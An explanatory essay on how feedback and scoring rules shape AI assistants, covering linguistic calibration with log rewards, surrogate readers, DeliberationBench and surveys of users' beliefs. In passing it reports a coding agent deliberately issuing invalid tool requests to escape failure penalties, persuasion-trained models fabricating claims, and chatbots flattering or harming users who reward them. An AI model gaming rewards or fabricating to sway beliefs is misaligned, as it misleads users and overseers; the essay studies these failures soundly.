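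Companies may also be unable to connect an outcome with the advice behind it. *Straight to the Product* (2026) followed people from an AI assistant's answers to online shops. After 9.3% of answers that named a specific product, the person searched for that product by name, about 24 times the usual rate. The shops' records showed these visits as ordinary searches. If a disappointed customer then returned the product, the shop would not know about the conversation, and the assistant's developer would not know about the return.

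*The User Asks, Platforms Compete* (2026) simulates a market that connects the two. After each purchase, the user's AI agent compares a review of the product with the reasons the selling platform gave for recommending it, and records how reliable those reasons were. This is more precise than a satisfaction rating because it distinguishes false promises from other causes of disappointment. But the agent updates its record only for the platform that made the sale, so a platform's record doesn't improve when its honesty loses it a customer.

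After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI planned to give long-term satisfaction more weight. A few months later, it said in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) that it was improving how it measured long-term usefulness, but did not explain how. It also said that it looks at whether people return daily, weekly or monthly. Return visits happen later than a thumbs-up, but they are no better at revealing a mistake that the user has not noticed.

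Cursor's Tab feature learns from whether programmers immediately accept a suggestion. Jackson and colleagues also measured whether edits by Cursor's coding agent stayed in the code and whether users sent dissatisfied replies. After the agent was trained on users' responses, edit retention rose by 2.28% and dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13%. Programmers who keep an edit have usually had some chance to see whether it works, although it may still contain an undiscovered bug.

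The agent also learned to deliberately make invalid requests to tools, such as the one for reading files, on tasks it would probably fail. Cursor had been discarding examples that contained invalid requests, so the agent avoided the penalty for failing until Cursor began to count them as failures.

Cursor can release a new version of the agent every five hours and usually gets feedback within an hour of an edit. Jackson and colleagues want the data to come from the version they are training, because data from older versions would make training harder and increase the risk of over-optimisation. Feedback from a bug that took a month to appear would apply to a version many releases old.

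## Rewarding text for the forecasts its readers make

If developers already know the answer to a question, they can score a reader's belief about it without waiting to see how her decision turns out. In *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, Band, Li and colleagues (2024) used such scores to train language models. A reader sees a model's text and then gives a probability for each possible answer to a related question. The model's reward is the logarithm of the probability she gave to the true answer.

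A forecaster is *calibrated* if, for example, the things she gives a 40% chance turn out to be true 40% of the time. Earlier researchers applied the idea to single statements, such as a guess at a city's name with an admission of doubt. A paragraph is harder to judge because it makes many claims and has no single level of confidence. Band and colleagues call a model *linguistically calibrated* if people who read its text make calibrated forecasts.

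### An overconfident text and an honest one

Suppose a question has two possible answers, A and B, and A has a 0.6 chance of being right given the evidence. The table shows the reward for a text, depending on how confident the reader is in A after reading it.

| Reader's probability for A | Reward if A is right | Reward if B is right | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | −0.69 | −0.69 | −0.69 |
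| 60% | −0.51 | −0.92 | −0.67 |
| 80% | −0.22 | −1.61 | −0.78 |
| 95% | −0.05 | −3.00 | −1.23 |

Text that leaves readers 95% sure of A gets an average reward of −1.23, while text that leaves them 60% sure gets −0.67. The overconfident text gets a slightly higher reward when A is right but a much lower one when B is right. Its average reward is also lower than that of text that leaves readers at 50%, as if they had learned nothing.

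Rewarding approval might well favour the overconfident text, which sounds more expert and gives a clear answer. *LACIE* (Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal, 2024) cites earlier research which found that models trained on human feedback expressed their confidence less accurately, and attributed this to feedback that penalised hedging. Rewarding only the accuracy of readers' choices would not help, since both texts lead readers to choose A and to be right 60% of the time.

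A reward for changing beliefs would also favour the overconfident text, and it can encourage fabrication. In one test in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026), training on a simulated listener's change of belief raised the number of fabricated claims from about one per game to more than six. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) found that conversations moved people's confidence an average of 33 points towards the assistant's answer, with no evidence that true answers persuaded them more than false ones. If a reader started at 50% and moved that far, a reward for belief change would be the same whether the answer was right or wrong, but the log reward would be −0.19 for a right answer and −1.77 for a wrong one.

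Developers may be able to make scores that reward honesty agree more closely with people's approval. In *Aligned Textual Scoring Rules*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2025) searched proper scoring rules for text to find the one that best matched a reference score, such as human ratings. The rule they found agreed with people's preferences better than earlier methods did and was still proper.

### Two stages of training

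Band and colleagues started with Llama 2 7B, a small model that seldom expressed doubt. In the first stage, they had it write eight paragraphs in response to each of 10,000 requests. Claude 2, a larger model from Anthropic, merged each set of eight into one paragraph and stated each claim with a confidence that matched how often the claim appeared. If nearly all the paragraphs gave the same answer, the summary might give that answer with 90% confidence. The researchers then trained Llama to write such summaries itself. This taught it to express doubt where its own answers varied, but a model can also make the same mistake in all eight paragraphs, which would lead to a summary that states the mistake with high confidence.

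The second stage used the log reward and questions from a large trivia collection. The researchers turned each question into a request for a paragraph on its subject. One request was for a paragraph about a classic novel whose young hero hides in an apple barrel on a ship. The researchers scored that paragraph by how much probability a reader would give to the answer, *Treasure Island*, after reading it.

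The researchers trained a *surrogate reader* so that a person would not have to read every paragraph. Claude 2 first acted as the reader on 20,000 questions, with instructions to ignore what it already knew. Two smaller models then learned to imitate it. One listed the possible answers that a paragraph mentioned, and the other estimated the probability the paragraph gave to each.

Because the surrogate assigned a probability to each answer separately, its probabilities could add up to more than 1. A paragraph that led it to give 0.9 to both A and B would receive a reward of −0.11 whichever was right. The researchers therefore subtracted from the reward five times the distance between the total and 1, here 5 × 0.8 = 4. They proved that with any multiplier above 1, the true probabilities again receive the highest average reward.

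They also subtracted a penalty for differing from the model produced by the first stage, equal to 0.1 times the natural logarithm of how much more likely the new model was to write a given text. For a text that had become ten times as likely, the penalty was 0.1 × 2.30 = 0.23. The surrogate had learned from the earlier model's texts, so its forecasts were less reliable for very different ones. Without the penalty, the model might have found wording that led the surrogate, but not a person, to assign a high probability to the right answer. The penalty also meant that training no longer aimed purely at the best log score.

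### Results on familiar and unfamiliar questions

The researchers measured calibration by grouping texts according to the reader's confidence in her top answer. For each group they calculated the gap between average confidence and the share of answers that were right, then averaged the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. The table compares the new model with one they had trained with reinforcement learning and rewarded only for correct answers. Each cell gives accuracy, then the calibration gap in percentage points.

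| Test and reader | Trained for correctness | After the first stage | After both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia, human readers | 60%, 40 | 57%, 16 | 60%, 12 |
| Trivia, Claude as reader | 63%, 37 | 61%, 17 | 65%, 11 |
| Jeopardy questions, Claude | 64%, 36 | 62%, 16 | 66%, 9 |
| Science exams, Claude | 56%, 44 | 55%, 31 | 57%, 21 |
| Biomedical questions, Claude | 38%, 62 | 39%, 39 | 39%, 34 |
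| Biographies, claim by claim, Claude | 40%, 60 | 44%, 30 | 47%, 27 |

Most of the improvement over the model trained for correctness came simply from expressing doubt. Every claim in that model's texts was worded as fact, so its calibration gap equaled its error rate. The comparison with the first stage is a better test of the log reward. The reward clearly reduced the gap on trivia when Claude was the reader. The reduction was similar but less certain with human readers, who judged about 1,000 questions.

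The model had trained only on trivia, so the last four rows show how well what it learned carried over to other subjects. It kept its advantage over the other models, but its calibration was much worse on these subjects than on trivia. On biomedical questions, a gap of 34 points and an accuracy of 39% suggest that its texts conveyed about 73% confidence on average. A doctor who relied on that confidence would be badly misled, though less so than by the other models' texts.

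In the biographies, accuracy rose partly because the models were vaguer. Band and colleagues note that their models made more claims that were true but imprecise. Such claims count as correct in a test that checks every statement, but a reader who has to name a team or a birthplace learns little from them.

A model can also know a lot and still be poorly calibrated. GPT-4 answered 78% of the trivia questions correctly, far more than the small model, but its calibration gap was 22 points because it rarely expressed doubt.

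A text can have a small calibration gap without being useful. Suppose a model has a 0.9 chance of being right on half of its two-answer questions and 0.5 on the rest. It would be perfectly calibrated if it always said 70%, but readers could not tell its good answers from its guesses. The log score penalises always saying 70%, which earns −0.61 on average, compared with −0.51 for saying 90% or 50% as appropriate. Band and colleagues checked that their model used a wide range of confidence levels.

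### Later versions of the idea

Stengel-Eskin and colleagues published a related method a few weeks later, in which a simulated listener only accepts or rejects an answer. A model wrote ten responses to each of 10,000 trivia questions. The listener judged how confident each response sounded, with the answer blanked out so that it couldn't rely on its own knowledge. Training favoured right answers that the listener accepted and wrong ones it rejected. A wrong answer that it accepted counted as the worst result.

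They then tested the model on people, using 100 questions. People accepted 47% fewer wrong answers from the model than they had before it was trained, and did not reject significantly more right ones. The model had learned to hedge or say "I don't know" when it was likely to be wrong, and to sound more authoritative and add details when it was right. But training used only whether the listener accepted an answer, which is a coarser measure than the probability it gave that the answer was right. The listener accepted any answer with a probability above 0.66, so training could not distinguish text that raised the probability to 0.7 from text that raised it to 1.

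Jang, Cho and colleagues (2024) built on the original method in *Reliable Decision-Making via Calibration-Oriented Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, but objected that it requires training three models, relies on an unstable form of reinforcement learning, and does not apply directly to answers based on retrieved documents. They trained a forecaster to predict whether a user would decide correctly with the help of a given document, and left the writing model unchanged. To get training data, they had a simulated user attempt each question ten times and recorded the share of correct decisions. Their system uses the forecasts to choose among 20 documents and shows the user the predicted chance of a correct decision.

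*ConfTuner* (2025) and *RL-ARC* (2026) leave out the reader and score the confidence that the model itself states. This takes fewer resources, and the reward does not depend on a surrogate. But the reward doesn't measure what anyone believes, so a model could state its confidence perfectly even if readers ignored it.

The choice of scoring formula matters more when the model states its own confidence and no reader makes a forecast. In *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), a model earns 1 for a right answer and loses the squared difference between its stated confidence and the result. A model that honestly reports a probability p of being right earns p² on average, so answers that are more likely to be right always earn more. Replacing the squared penalty with the log score can reverse this. An answer with a 0.5 chance of being right would earn an average of 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19, while a certainly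 wrong answer stated with zero confidence would earn 0. Training could then favour answers that the model knows to be wrong. The reward for readers' forecasts avoids this problem because it depends on the probability readers give to the true answer, which barely rises when they rule out one wrong answer among many.

### Whether people read like the surrogate

Band and colleagues' human test shows what their texts convey to a careful reader, which is not quite the same as what people come to believe. The researchers told readers to interpret the text literally and ignore their own knowledge, and gave them the true answer so they could mark whether the text's main answer matched it. Of 117 people who took a first qualifying test, 32 passed, and the researchers kept the best 15 after a second test. They later dropped five whose judgements had stopped agreeing with Claude's.

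Even after this selection, people's readings of the model's confidence had a correlation of only 0.63 with Claude's. In a small sample where two people read the same text, they agreed better with each other (0.89). Claude was the model for the surrogate, so training may have rewarded some wording that people interpret differently from Claude.

Ordinary readers may respond weakly to stated confidence. In *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) had 304 Americans rate facts and opinions from 0 to 100, read an AI response, and rate them again. The responses contained hedges such as "might", assertions such as "undoubtedly", or neither. Hedged responses moved people 10.6 points towards the AI's position, neutral ones 15.6 and assertive ones 13.2. People therefore responded to the hedges, but assertive language did not have the largest effect. The researchers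 tested the neutral and assertive versions only against the hedged one, so the difference between neutral and assertive is less certain.

Participants also misread which side the AI was on in 9.8% of trials, and in 19.3% they moved away from its position. A surrogate that reads every sentence correctly would miss both reactions. However, the AI's responses expressed confidence in words, and percentages may be harder to misunderstand.

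Training on real readers' beliefs would create a different problem if those readers discount what they read. Suppose a claim has a 0.8 chance of being true, but readers who see "80%" end up only 65% sure. The model could get a higher reward by writing "95%" if that brought them to 80%. Their forecasts would be calibrated, but the text would be false, and anyone who took it literally would be overconfident. Developers could prevent this by also scoring the stated percentage against the truth.

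People also differ in how they interpret the same words. Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, therefore treat the confidence of a text as a range of readings instead of a single number. Suppose a text uses "likely" for a claim that has a 0.75 chance of being true. If half the readers take this as 90% and half as 60%, the average reading is right, but the average log score is −0.63, worse than the −0.56 if everyone read it as 75%. Their method rewrites answers with hedges whose typical readings match the intended confidence. But those readings came from a group of language models, so the method still needs to be tested on people.

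### Which questions count

A reward for readers' forecasts requires questions with known answers, and the choice of questions determines which beliefs count. Commercials for Doan's, for example, truthfully said that the pill contained an ingredient its rivals lacked, and viewers concluded that it worked better. The log reward would have favoured the commercials if the question had been whether Doan's contained a different ingredient, but counted against them if it had been whether any study had shown Doan's to work better.

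Band and colleagues based each request on the question they were going to ask, so the request indicated which fact would matter. A false claim elsewhere in the paragraph did not lower the model's reward unless it affected the reader's answer. The calibration gap was larger for the biographies, where such side claims were tested, than for the trivia, although the unfamiliar task may also explain this. Developers could reduce the problem by drawing questions at random after the model has written its text, including questions about things the text left out.

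Readers also tend to need the least help with questions that have known answers. Trivia collections contain no questions about whether a particular customer will like a television or whether a country should change its voting system.

### When there is no agreed answer

*DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) proposes comparing an AI system's influence on political questions with the effect of careful discussion among citizens. In a *deliberative poll*, organisers survey a random sample of the public, give them balanced briefing materials, and have them discuss the issues in small groups and question competing experts. They then survey the same people again. The change in their answers is meant to show how the public would think if it had time to consider the issues.

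DeliberationBench uses 65 proposals from four American polls held between 2019 and 2023, on topics including taxes, voting, energy and chatbot behaviour. The researchers recruited 4,088 Americans and randomly assigned each to one of 12 topics and one of six models, such as GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4. Three quarters discussed the topic with the model, which had no instructions to persuade them, and the rest talked to it about travel. Everyone rated the proposals from 0 to 10 before and after the conversation. These ratings measure attitudes, although the researchers often call them beliefs.

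Proposals that gained support in the deliberative polls also tended to gain support after conversations about them with AI systems. The relationship was statistically significant for both the general political questions (p = 0.02) and the questions about chatbots (p = 0.01). It did not appear among people who had talked about travel.

Deliberation in the polls had narrowed the gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican by 0.31 points, but the conversations with chatbots left it almost unchanged. The overall spread of opinions rose slightly, but not significantly more than in the travel group. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that chatbots may be more likely than political opponents to tell people what they want to hear, but did not test this.

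The six models had very similar effects on opinions, even though participants rated them quite differently. Participants found DeepSeek's model accurate, convincing and enjoyable, and rated GPT-5 lower on most of these qualities. A developer who used these ratings to choose between the two would have learned almost nothing about their effect on people's views.

Deliberative polls are a contestable standard. Hewitt and colleagues accept that nobody can choose the experts and write the briefing materials without any bias. They add that the ideal behind the polls comes from Western liberal democracy, that all their data are American, and that results go out of date. They left out immigration because too much had changed since the last poll. An AI system might also give people better information than the poll did and move their opinions in the opposite direction, and it would then score worse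 on the benchmark.

A harder objection is that the benchmark compares results without examining how a system achieved them. If a poll raised support for a proposal by half a point, a chatbot that used invented statistics to do the same would match it as well as an honest one. The citizens in the poll discussed the proposal under fair rules, but the benchmark doesn't require fair rules for the chatbot's conversations with users. Hewitt and colleagues advise against training models to match the polls, and with only 65 known targets, a model could easily learn which way to push users. The benchmark is more useful as a warning that someone should read a system's conversations if it consistently moves people in the opposite direction from the polls, especially in ways that benefit its developer.

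### Asking a few users what they believe

Asking people is expensive at the scale of training. Band and colleagues paid $0.85 for each human judgement. Their second stage ran for 1,500 steps in batches of 512 texts, or about 768,000 texts, so using human readers would have cost around $650,000 for one small model.

Questions also interrupt people and can intrude on their privacy. A company that asks a user how likely she thinks it is that she has cancer, or that an election was rigged, is collecting very private information. A question can also change the belief it is meant to measure. Students in Deutsch and Gerard's experiment became harder to influence once they had written down their own judgement. Similarly, a closed question about an advertisement can suggest a claim that viewers had not noticed.

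A company can limit these problems by asking a small random sample of users one question each. Some would answer before reading the AI system's text and others afterwards, so nobody would have to answer twice. The difference between the groups would show what the text added to what people already knew. To test whether users of a new version are right more often than users of the old one, the company would need about 1,600 answers for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of five percentage points, whether it has a million users or a billion. If only one user in 20 replied, it would have to ask about 32,000 for each version, and those who replied might not be typical.

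The sample can also correct a signal that is easier to collect. Suppose a surrogate reader estimates that users gave the true answer an average probability of 0.80 over a million conversations. The company questions users after 1,000 of these conversations, chosen at random. For these, the surrogate's average estimate is 0.79, but the users' average is 0.67. The surrogate's estimates are therefore 0.12 too high on average, and the corrected figure for all the conversations is 0.68. If the surrogate's errors for individual users have a standard deviation of 0.25, the correction has a standard error of only 0.008.

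The same answers would show whether approval can be trusted. If a new version gets more thumbs-up while users give less probability to the true answers, it has become better at pleasing people and worse at informing them. The company would have to keep the users' answers out of training, or the next model could learn to do well on predictable questions. It would also have to find out the true answers, which may cost more than asking the users.

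A random sample is least informative about small groups. In Williams and colleagues' simulation, the chatbot gave harmful advice only to the 2% of users who rewarded it. A sample of 1,000 would include about 20 of them, and their answers would hardly change the average. To notice the harm, a company would have to question more of the people it thinks are vulnerable and report their results separately.
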